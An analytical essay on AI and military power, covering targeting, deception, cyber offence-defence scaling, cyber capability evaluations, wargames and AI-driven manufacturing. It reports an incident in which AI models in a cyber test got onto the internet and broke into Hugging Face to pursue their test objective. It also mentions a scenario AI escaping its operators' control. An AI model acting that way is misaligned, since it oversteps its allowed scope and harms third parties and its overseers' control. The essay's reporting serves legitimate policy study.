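The case for AI as a decisive weapon is often a case about finding things. Satellites, radars and listening posts collect far more than analysts can read, and AI can sort it, pick out likely targets and suggest which aircraft should attack them. The American military did this in Iran with the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, which pools intelligence in one display and now includes large language models. Planners used AI to rank targets and assemble groups of aircraft to strike them, and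 frequently redirected planes that were already in flight. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models on a battlefield. (Israel had reportedly used older machine-learning systems to recommend targets in Gaza.)

The 13,000 strikes amount to more than 330 a day. It is unclear how much of that pace came from AI and how much from having many aircraft and little opposition in the air. Finding and hitting so many targets also did not give the United States what it wanted from the war.

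RAND expects AI to help forces hide as well, and thinks the fog of war might even get thicker. It describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", software that would manage deception across a whole force. The software would move swarms of decoys, time real troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic, and reveal some real units at moments chosen to confuse the enemy. Armies have always tried to deceive each other, but famous successes such as the phantom armies before D-Day often depended on a few talented amateurs, whereas software could make such deception routine.

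A hypothetical example shows why decoys are effective. Suppose an army hides 20 missile launchers among 400 decoys, and the enemy's AI recognises 90 per cent of the launchers but also mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for launchers. It will report 58 targets, of which only 18 are real. If the enemy improves its AI until it mistakes only 1 per cent of the decoys, it will report 22 targets, including the same 18 launchers. The army would then need 4,000 decoys to produce as many false targets as before. Which side gains from better AI therefore depends on whether decoys get cheaper faster than sensors and software get better at rejecting them.

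RAND also argues on theoretical grounds that combining data from many sensors into one accurate picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the guarantee concerns exact answers to the worst cases and a commander may need only a good approximation. RAND's stronger point is that even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it did not have. For example, if no sensor saw a launcher leave its shed, no amount of computing would reveal where it went.

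Other military analysts have also linked AI to deception. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up AI's main use in the short to medium term as "find and fool", because AI is better than people at spotting things in clutter but is easy to fool. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) discussed whether deception would be AI's "killer app". *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, lists AI and uncrewed systems among six technologies that are changing deception, but also describes how cheaper sensing and precise long-range weapons are making the battlefield easier to watch.

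Evidence from Ukraine so far suggests that finders have the advantage over hiders, at least near the front, where troops who gather in large numbers soon come under attack. Scharre advises the American military to spend more on camouflage and decoys and to spread its forces out. RAND's deception software is still a proposal, and RAND's claim that hiders can keep up with finders is less certain than its claim that hiders will have new tools.

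### Command and the speed of decisions

RAND expects armies that use AI to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. AI could in principle allow one headquarters to direct every unit, or allow swarms of drones to fight without any headquarters, but RAND expects neither extreme. Headquarters and front-line units each have information the other lacks. AI can help both reason better without supplying that missing information, especially when the enemy is jamming the links between them.

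This conclusion seems safer than RAND's findings on numbers and hiding, because it doesn't assume anything about how good AI will become. The arrangement may still change a great deal in practice. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI not only speeds up existing staff work but also takes over much of the thinking that officers used to do in sequence. Scharre expects commanders to give orders to swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones that coordinate among themselves, and he thinks this will push armies towards less hierarchical structures.

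People who expect the leader in AI to win decisively often point to the speed of command. Two executives at Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military, argue that groups of AI agents will watch the battlefield, plan and act faster than any human officer, and that this advantage would be great enough to deter war (The Washington Times, 2026). They admit that today's tools mostly help junior staff summarise emails and draft memos. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) claims that "tempo beats mass". It found that small staffs working with AI produced more workable options, faster, than larger traditional staffs. This is some evidence that AI speeds up planning, though having more options may not lead to more victories.

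Lanchester's square law suggests that speed alone is a poor substitute for numbers. If faster decisions double the rate at which each unit destroys the enemy, fighting strength rises as much as it would with 41 per cent more units. To be evenly matched, a force outnumbered three to one would need each of its units to destroy opponents nine times as fast as each enemy unit does.

Speed is worth much more if it lets a commander catch the enemy divided. A force of 100 units would lose to 140 of equal quality fighting together. But if it could attack one group of 70 before the other arrived, it would destroy that group and have about 71 units left, just enough to beat the second. A side that always moved first could repeat this in battle after battle. But it would need to know where the enemy's groups were, and the enemy would be trying to hide them. It would also need aircraft, fuel and ammunition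 in the right places, and AI cannot move those as fast as it makes decisions.

### Which advantages spread and which concentrate

Scharre argues that the United States has no discernible advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. Because companies develop AI and commercial technology spreads quickly, he expects every army and armed group to have similar tools soon. The advantage would then go to whoever learns to use them first. He cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, in which the average technological gap between opponents was less than three years. The comparison may understate how much an AI lead matters, because AI changes far more in three years than tanks did in the same length of time during the Cold War.

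Scharre does not expect everything to spread. He recommends tighter controls on chips because an army needs computing power to run AI at scale, even if it has the same models as its rival. If two armies have equally good planning agents, the one that can run ten times as many can examine more plans and track more targets. He thinks the right policies might stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, which would give the American military more time to adapt but no permanent advantage.

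Cheap drones, simple autonomous guidance and decoys are likely to spread, because they use commercial parts and an enemy can often copy what it sees or captures. The models that sort intelligence will probably also spread within months. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) also starts from the wide spread of military AI, and describes the contest as a race for "analytic superiority", which an army has to win by using its data well.

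Computing power, satellite networks, stealth aircraft and control of the air are much harder to copy than drones, and a few rich states will probably keep most of them. AI can make these advantages more valuable by helping commanders decide where to send their best aircraft, or by letting a stealth fighter direct a group of expendable drones. A leading state that combined them with a large drone force would have both quality and numbers. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues think large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could allow the United States to deter or defeat a major power with a bigger force (*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, 2026), so drones need not favour only the weaker side.

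The United States has not yet built such a force. Its 2023 Replicator programme was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists autonomous drones among the AI technologies that are hardest for the American military to adopt, and recommends that the military accept more risk and discard failures sooner. Wartime pressure can speed up deployment. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half.

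Even at that pace, a leader six months ahead would lose its software advantage well before it had built the drones to use it, unless it already had them or could build them much faster. The leader might not need the head start against a weaker state with few satellites and no control of its own airspace. Against China, it would have to win with weapons it could field almost at once, or keep China short of chips for years.

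## What a lead in AI cyber operations could do

Cyberattacks are the most obvious way for the leading state to use its advantage before rivals catch up, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. The state could run as many copies of a new model against a rival's networks as its chips allowed. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the US Senate to imagine an AI company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of people in the field. The most extreme result he described was a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim completely unable to retaliate with cyberattacks of its own.

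Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that people have long described cyberweapons as strategic, but that attackers have almost always used them tactically and have rarely achieved broad, sustained effects. He says this is because attackers struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complex secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts, which he thinks has limited strategic results more than the other two problems.

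### What a national-scale attack needs

To hurt a whole country through its computers, an attacker needs software flaws that let outsiders do things the designers never intended. The most valuable are zero-days, which the software's makers and users do not yet know about. The attacker must also get into important networks, such as those of power companies, banks and ports, and stay there unnoticed, perhaps for years, because it cannot count on breaking into all of them on the day of the attack. The damage must come when it serves some purpose and last longer than the victim needs to restart its systems.

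AI greatly reduces the work of finding software flaws, and it is starting to reduce the work of breaking into networks. Attacking hundreds of companies, each with its own mix of software, would once have required many skilled teams. Copies of an AI model could do much of that work.

AI's effect on the attacker's other needs is smaller or less certain. It can help intruders stay hidden, but it can also help defenders look for them. The right moment to attack depends mostly on politics and on what the attacker's other forces are ready to do. How long the damage lasts depends largely on whether the victim has backups, spare equipment and engineers who can run systems by hand. Predicting the effects also remains hard, because an attacker can rehearse on a copy of a program but not on a copy of another country's economy.

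### How the balance changes as both sides improve

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how it changes when both sides invest more. They compare defence to a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is of little use because the attacker goes round it, but doubling its length closes the gap and makes it much more than twice as effective.

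Software has a similar property because the number of flaws in it is finite. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. If each side searches at random, the number that only the attacker knows about is on average

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

as long as neither side finds more than *N*. The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw. In a system with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the attacker is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it has none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

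The same pattern appears over time. Suppose a country's software has 1,000 flaws that nobody has found. Each month the attacker finds a fixed share of the flaws it does not know about, and defenders find and patch a fixed share of those still open. The attacker then has this many usable flaws:

| Attacker finds each month | Defenders patch each month | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
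|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 249 | 203 | 73 |
| 20% | 20% | 160 | 193 | 64 | 5 |
| 20% | 5% | 190 | 542 | 503 | 291 |
| 5% | 20% | 40 | 69 | 32 | 3 |

When both sides work at 10 per cent a month, the attacker's stock peaks at about 250 after six or seven months. If both work twice as fast, the peak is just as high, but it comes after three months and ends sooner. The dangerous case is a fast attacker facing slow defenders, where the stock exceeds 550 in the seventh month and is still near 300 after two years. A lead in AI can create that case, and so can slow patching, even in a country with excellent AI.

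Unlike in this example, programmers keep adding flaws to real software. If they added 20 a month in the first row, the attacker's stock would level off at about 95 instead of falling towards zero. AI could increase or reduce the number of new flaws, since it writes a growing share of new code but can also check code before anyone uses it. The two sides may also find the same flaws, especially if they use similar tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would favour the defender. They also discuss the security researcher Eric Rescorla's opposing argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the particular flaws that defenders fix, so fixing them does little good. In their model, this holds when both sides find only a few flaws, but not once defenders can find most of them.

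### The case for defence, and the interval before it wins

Under the scaling model, defence will probably gain from AI in the long run, but only after a dangerous interval. Defenders win once they can find most of the flaws in their own systems faster than programmers add new ones. Until then, better tools on both sides may give attackers more flaws to exploit. In the meantime a country needs cyber resilience, the ability to keep operating through an attack. Burdette and his colleagues at RAND advise the American military to look for uses of AI that build on this resilience.

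The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term openings for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, but for a different reason. AI agents break into systems faster than any human team, but they make enough noise to alert the victim. This is a serious problem for a state that needs to stay hidden in one particular network, though not much of one for a criminal who will take whatever he can get. People can guide the agents to keep them quiet, but the attacker then loses the speed that made automation attractive. This argument depends on agents remaining noisy, so it supports a long-term defensive advantage less strongly than the argument that flaws run out.

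Costs may favour the attacker. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, points out that the most powerful AI is becoming more expensive to run. A defender may be unable to afford the best model for every system it owns, while an attacker can afford to aim the same model at a few of them. The scaling model does not account for this, because it measures each side's effort in flaws found and leaves out the cost of finding them. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars seem to lean towards thinking that cyberspace has favoured offence, but they had not reached a consensus even before AI complicated the question.

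The interval could last much longer for some systems than for others. A browser can update itself overnight, but a water company may have to shut down a pump to update its software, and some old equipment no longer has a manufacturer to write a patch. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw, then exploit it on systems that lack the patch.

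### What tests have measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are short exercises in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed them 73 per cent of the time.

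AISI also built a longer test, "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

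AISI measures the trend by estimating how long a task, in human working time, the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

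These estimates are uncertain. Only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, relying on experts' guesses for the rest. AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure for them, so the tests are now too easy to show how good the strongest models are or how fast they are improving.

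On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. When tested on a set of 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and exploited two other, previously unknown flaws.

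OpenAI was judging its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the danger because the classification committed it to costly precautions. The published results mostly concern software flaws, so they are good evidence that AI has made zero-days cheaper but much weaker evidence that AI can cause a nationwide blackout.

### What the simulations leave out

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive software. The model starts inside the network and is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. An attack on a country would involve many networks, some well defended and some not, and the attacker might have to remain in them for months.

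In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cyber test found a way onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to pursue their test objective. According to *Red Kraken*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the models combined stolen passwords and other credentials with previously unknown flaws. The incident shows that AI agents can break into a real company that has its own security. But the Irregular Warfare Initiative notes that Hugging Face noticed the break-in, so the incident is poor evidence that agents can stay inside a company's systems.

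We also learn little from the tests about how much defenders gain from the same models. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes one attempt to find out, in which the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for insecure settings in their own cloud systems. AISI adds that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. To test the balance between attack and defence, researchers would have to run attacking and defending models against each other. AISI says it is now adding active defences to its simulations.

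### Who gets the strongest tools first

AI companies have begun to keep their best cyber tools from the public. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic said Mythos was too powerful for general release. In April 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that some American agencies had access to it, including the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute, but that CISA, which helps protect civilian infrastructure, did not. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign governments.

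OpenAI released Astra widely in September but limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and plans to give more defenders access later. The public version is supposed to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards monitor the requests it doesn't refuse.

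These restrictions give the companies and their chosen users a near-monopoly that probably lasts for months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best models anyone can download trailed the best restricted ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is based on two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of them Chinese. Users can remove any safeguards from these models, and the developers cannot withdraw the models.

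The monopoly might last longer than these figures suggest. GLM-5.2 matched Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when an open model will make the same jump. The monopoly might also be shorter, because a rival government could have better models than any it lets outsiders download. Cost will not hold followers back for long. AISI paid roughly 85 dollars for a full-length attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimates 46 dollars for GLM-5.2.

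A state's gain from a few months of exclusive access depends on how it uses them. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If they patch 20 per cent of the open flaws each month, as in the second row of the table, a six-month head start removes about three-quarters of them. At 5 per cent a month, it removes only about a quarter. An intelligence agency can use the same months to break into foreign networks. That access may outlast the monopoly, because a rival that later obtains an equally good model still has to find the intruders already inside. Outsiders would find this lead in access very hard to measure.

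Governments that do not host the leading companies have less control over the timing. If the leader's allies have to wait for the strongest defensive tools, they could be almost as exposed as its rivals. Some European governments have practised for an AI emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

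### RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise

RAND has explored how American leaders might react if a rival got such tools first. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work. RAND ran one of these exercises six times in 2025, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. The players were RAND analysts and outside experts, joined in some sessions by former senior national-security officials.

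In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which analyses, writes and repairs software automatically. American spies then start to lose their years-old access to Chinese networks, because China is patching software flaws at unprecedented speed. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telephone companies. Other attacks cripple networks in Taiwan shortly before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive. China's government might have ordered the attacks, the AI might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might be exploiting the confusion.

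Many players wanted to escalate. Some argued for sabotaging LING MAO, the Chinese system, some for using America's remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the idea of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several said the United States had to "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in power, and some thought this justified risking retaliation. Yet they knew little about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed.

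The first alarming event in the scenario is an improvement in China's defences. In the table, defenders who patch 20 per cent of flaws a month leave an attacker that finds 5 per cent with almost nothing after two years. An intelligence agency in the attacker's position would see its access disappearing and might feel pressure to use it. Better defence may eventually make everyone safer but may cause a crisis while it spreads, particularly if one side gets it first.

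The exercise is better evidence of which arguments would come up in a crisis than of what a president would decide. The players faced no real consequences, and RAND wrote the scenario so that bad news arrived every few days. All of them played Americans, so the exercise did not test how Chinese leaders would interpret an American attack on LING MAO. Even so, officials seem to find it useful practice. In May 2026, Sunnylands, a conference centre in California, and RAND included a "cyber surprise" exercise in their retreat for senior officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of AI companies.

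Members of the House of Representatives played a related game in July 2026, in which China had AI as capable as Mythos. In the version reported by EIN Presswire, China begins a huge military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, and suspected Chinese hackers attack American ports, railways and airports. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, while others seem meant to preserve access for later. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the players, said afterwards that China was "no longer months behind". AISI's measurements from the same month do not support that claim, at least for models that outsiders can test.

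### Why coercion by cyberattack is difficult

A state that wants to coerce another has to convince it that worse will follow if it refuses and that the pain will stop if it agrees. Cyberattacks are badly suited to this. The victim can patch the flaws if the attacker describes which ones it plans to use, but may not believe a vague threat. A state can parade missiles, by contrast, without making them useless. A demonstration cyberattack is more convincing than a vague threat, but it uses up some of the flaws the attacker has found and sets defenders looking for the rest.

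A large lead in AI could weaken this constraint. A state that finds new flaws faster than its victim can patch them does not mind losing a few. In the third row of the table, the attacker has 542 usable flaws after six months and is still finding others, so it could use 50 in a demonstration and threaten to repeat it. Lost access is harder to replace than lost flaws, because the attacker has to break in again while the victim is on guard, but a leading state with thousands of capable agents might manage to do so for a time.

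The attacker also needs to know roughly what the damage will be. If an attack meant to cause a brief power cut leaves hospitals without electricity for weeks, the victim may treat it as an act of war. If it causes only an hour's inconvenience, the attacker has shown weakness. AI might improve these predictions, but Sulmeyer expects it to help less with them than with the supply of experts.

Victims also recover from cyberattacks. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four zero-days in the Windows operating system, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe. It damaged machines that are hard to replace, but Iran went on enriching uranium. In a larger test, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, cyberattacks played only a small part (Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke, "Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's ...", 2022, cited in CNAS 2025). Both cases predate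 capable AI agents, which could attack again during the recovery, but they still give reason to doubt that a country would surrender because its computers had stopped working.

A victim that loses in cyberspace can still retaliate by imposing sanctions, seizing ships or firing missiles, and a nuclear power could also use nuclear weapons. A "splendid" cyber strike in Mitre's sense disables only the victim's ability to reply with cyberattacks. To prevent other kinds of retaliation, the attacker would also have to disable the victim's conventional forces and perhaps its nuclear command systems, which would greatly increase the danger of nuclear war.

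Smaller demands may be more likely to succeed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*, reports on an exercise whose organisers want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taiwan's government without starting open war. Repeated disruption might wear down a government that would not give in after a single blackout. It also makes retaliation harder to justify, especially if nobody can prove who is responsible.

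In wartime, a cyberattack can be useful even if it persuades no one and its effects last only as long as the operation it supports. Ferren, Segal and Doshi write in *The Cyber Gap* that China has built its hacking apparatus both to gain leverage in peacetime and to cause havoc during a conflict, and that the United States lacks the defences or credible deterrent to counter it. If an attack closed American ports and railways for a week, the United States could recover from the damage, but reinforcements might reach Taiwan a week late. China would benefit from the delay only if its ships and troops were ready to use it.

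## Whether AI-driven manufacturing could outbuild every rival

A six-month lead in AI models gives a state little advantage if its weapons take years to build, but it would give far more to a state whose factories could turn out drones, missiles and ships many times faster than its rivals'. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security* that general technological advances and long-run shifts in economic strength have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons. AI could cause such a shift if it ran factories and controlled robots, because the robots could then build more robots. Outbuilding rivals is the slowest route to dominance, and strategists discuss it less than cyberweapons or superintelligent software.

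### How factories could multiply

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops in which AI helps to produce more or better AI. In the software loop, AI does research that improves AI, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train each new model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which manufacturers need many months to produce in quantity. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the physical work, from mining the raw materials to running the chip factories, and a new factory takes years to build.

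The chip production loop is the slowest, but Davidson and his colleagues consider it the most likely to keep accelerating. Setting aside regulation and conflict, they estimate the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Software improvements get harder to find, whereas twice as many robots can build twice as many machines.

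Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applies the same reasoning to all of industry. He uses input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder calculates how fast the machines could reproduce themselves if AI and robots replaced every worker in the 402 industries of the 2017 American tables while production methods stayed the same.

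If each dollar's worth of plant produces *g* dollars' worth of new plant a year, after repairs, and the owners reinvest everything, the stock of plant doubles every

ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / *g* years

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives a growth rate, *g*, of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours and 0.79 if they run as hard as they would in an emergency. The economy would then double in about 15 months or 10 to 11 months, respectively. Today's economy grows much more slowly because there are no workers to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots could staff those factories cheaply. A 30,000-dollar robot that works around the clock in place of people paid 30 dollars an hour recovers its cost in six weeks. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder finds that the economy would still double in just over two years if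 robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects.

Trammell and Korinek agree that machines able to replicate themselves would greatly raise growth, but most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points at most. Binder replies that these economists are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. His own result depends just as heavily on the prediction that it will. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and has so far found no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

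### What the doubling time does to an arms race

Suppose A and B start with equal stocks of arms. A's stock doubles every year, while B's grows by 5 per cent a year. After five years A has 2⁵, or 32, times its original stock, and B has 1.05⁵, or 1.28, times its own. A therefore has 25 times as many arms as B. If A's doubling time is *T* years, its advantage after *t* years is

2^(*t*/*T*) / 1.05^*t*

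| A's doubling time | A's advantage after 2 years | A's advantage after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 to 1 | 800 to 1 |
| 1 year | 3.6 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 2 years | 1.8 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 4 years | 1.3 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 10 years | 1.04 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

A modest error in the estimated doubling time can therefore change the forecast from overwhelming superiority to an ordinary advantage, or the reverse. Binder's estimates alone cover much of the table. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months if producers redesign their factories for speed. An economy that reinvested only half its output would take 20 months to double.

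If B acquires the same technology two years after A, both then grow at the same pace, and A permanently keeps the advantage shown in the two-year column. With a yearly doubling, that advantage is 3.6 to 1. Binder's figure of four times the production ignores B's growth in the meantime. A six-month head start, about the size of the American lead in AI models, would leave A with only 1.4 times as many arms as B.

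The arithmetic also assumes A's output starts doubling at once. In Binder's model of the transition, machinery and metals can double within months because the present economy makes so little of them, but energy production cannot double in the first two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can. With realistic construction delays and savings, he expects energy production to take four to five years to double, and a little over two more years to double again. If A's stock of arms grew only as fast as its energy output, A would have about twice as many arms as B after five years, instead of 25 times as many.

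Arms production can grow faster than the economy as a whole because it makes up only a small share of it. A country that raised military spending from 3 to 30 per cent of its output would have ten times the budget without any economic growth. But a rival could do the same without AI.

### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, starts from the premise that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The savings would come mainly from automating intellectual work and would not depend on robots. He cites an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, around the same level as real estate. The index is a guide to which industries AI will affect, but it does not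 measure how far their costs will fall.

Pimpale also uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration, legal work and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for production and launches, including materials, components and technicians. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. To cut total costs to a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production and launch costs to between a fifth and a third of their present level.

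Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper as well. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, because the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. He expects even larger savings in defence, where contractors face heavy paperwork and pay more for staff with security clearances.

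But a government could already lower the price of a star tracker by ordering thousands of them. Testing takes equipment and time as well as engineers' work. Companies developing new rockets probably spend a larger share on research than the maker of an established artillery shell. The accounts therefore support a two- to threefold saving if AI can do the engineers' work. A tenfold saving would also need something like mass production or capable robots.

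A tenfold fall in cost may also be too small to produce the advantage Pimpale describes. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, which would end the defender's disadvantage but not give it the tenfold advantage in Pimpale's example. The difference matters most for what cheap hardware could do to nuclear forces.

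### What could hold the factories back

Power plants are expensive and slow to build, which is why energy lags behind in Binder's model. The United States is already short of the electricians, line workers and other tradespeople needed to build data centres and their energy supply (Lichtenberg, 2026). Robots might eventually do this work, but people would have to build the first robot factories and the power stations that supply them. At today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly still, doubling closer to every two years than every year.

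The world has enough minerals for the economy to double several times. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment for the same output as the best deposits run out. Oil is the exception, because building enough plant for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. But a single country can run short much sooner if a rival controls the supply. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in the motors of drones and robots, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025.

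Advanced chips could be a harder limit. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Binder argues that advanced chips are a small part of the machinery a robot economy needs, and that enough investment can make up for long lead times. Some readers of his series doubt that money can rapidly expand such a complex industry. Input-output tables can't settle the dispute, because they combine a few irreplaceable machines with a large sector of ordinary ones. Binder acknowledges that he may have missed a bottleneck as a result.

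The number of chips a robot workforce would need is also very uncertain. Binder calculates that a server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers, but he relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of up to 10,000. If he is right, a country with far fewer chips than the United States could still staff its factories with robots, but if robots need a hundred times as much computing as he calculates, the country with the most chips would have a large advantage.

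Machine tools will be scarce at first because the few that exist will be needed to make more. Permits are a political obstacle, though Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, since the work would move to a more permissive state or country. If output doubles every year, each year a country spends waiting for permits halves its output relative to a rival that has already started.

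Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task, which may be the hardest. Testing a new missile is a likely example. It also requires time on a test range, which extra workers cannot provide.

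### Models in one country, factories in another

The United States leads in AI models, but China has far more factories. By World Bank figures, China accounts for a little under 30 per cent of world manufacturing by value and the United States for about 17 per cent. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total of 542,000. CSIS reports that China also builds more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, while the United States builds about 0.1 per cent.

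| | China | United States | China's advantage | Years for the US to catch up if its output doubled yearly and China's stood still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing | 29% | 17% | 1.7 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 | 8.6 to 1 | 3.1 |
| Share of commercial shipbuilding | over 50% | 0.1% | over 500 to 1 | about 9 |

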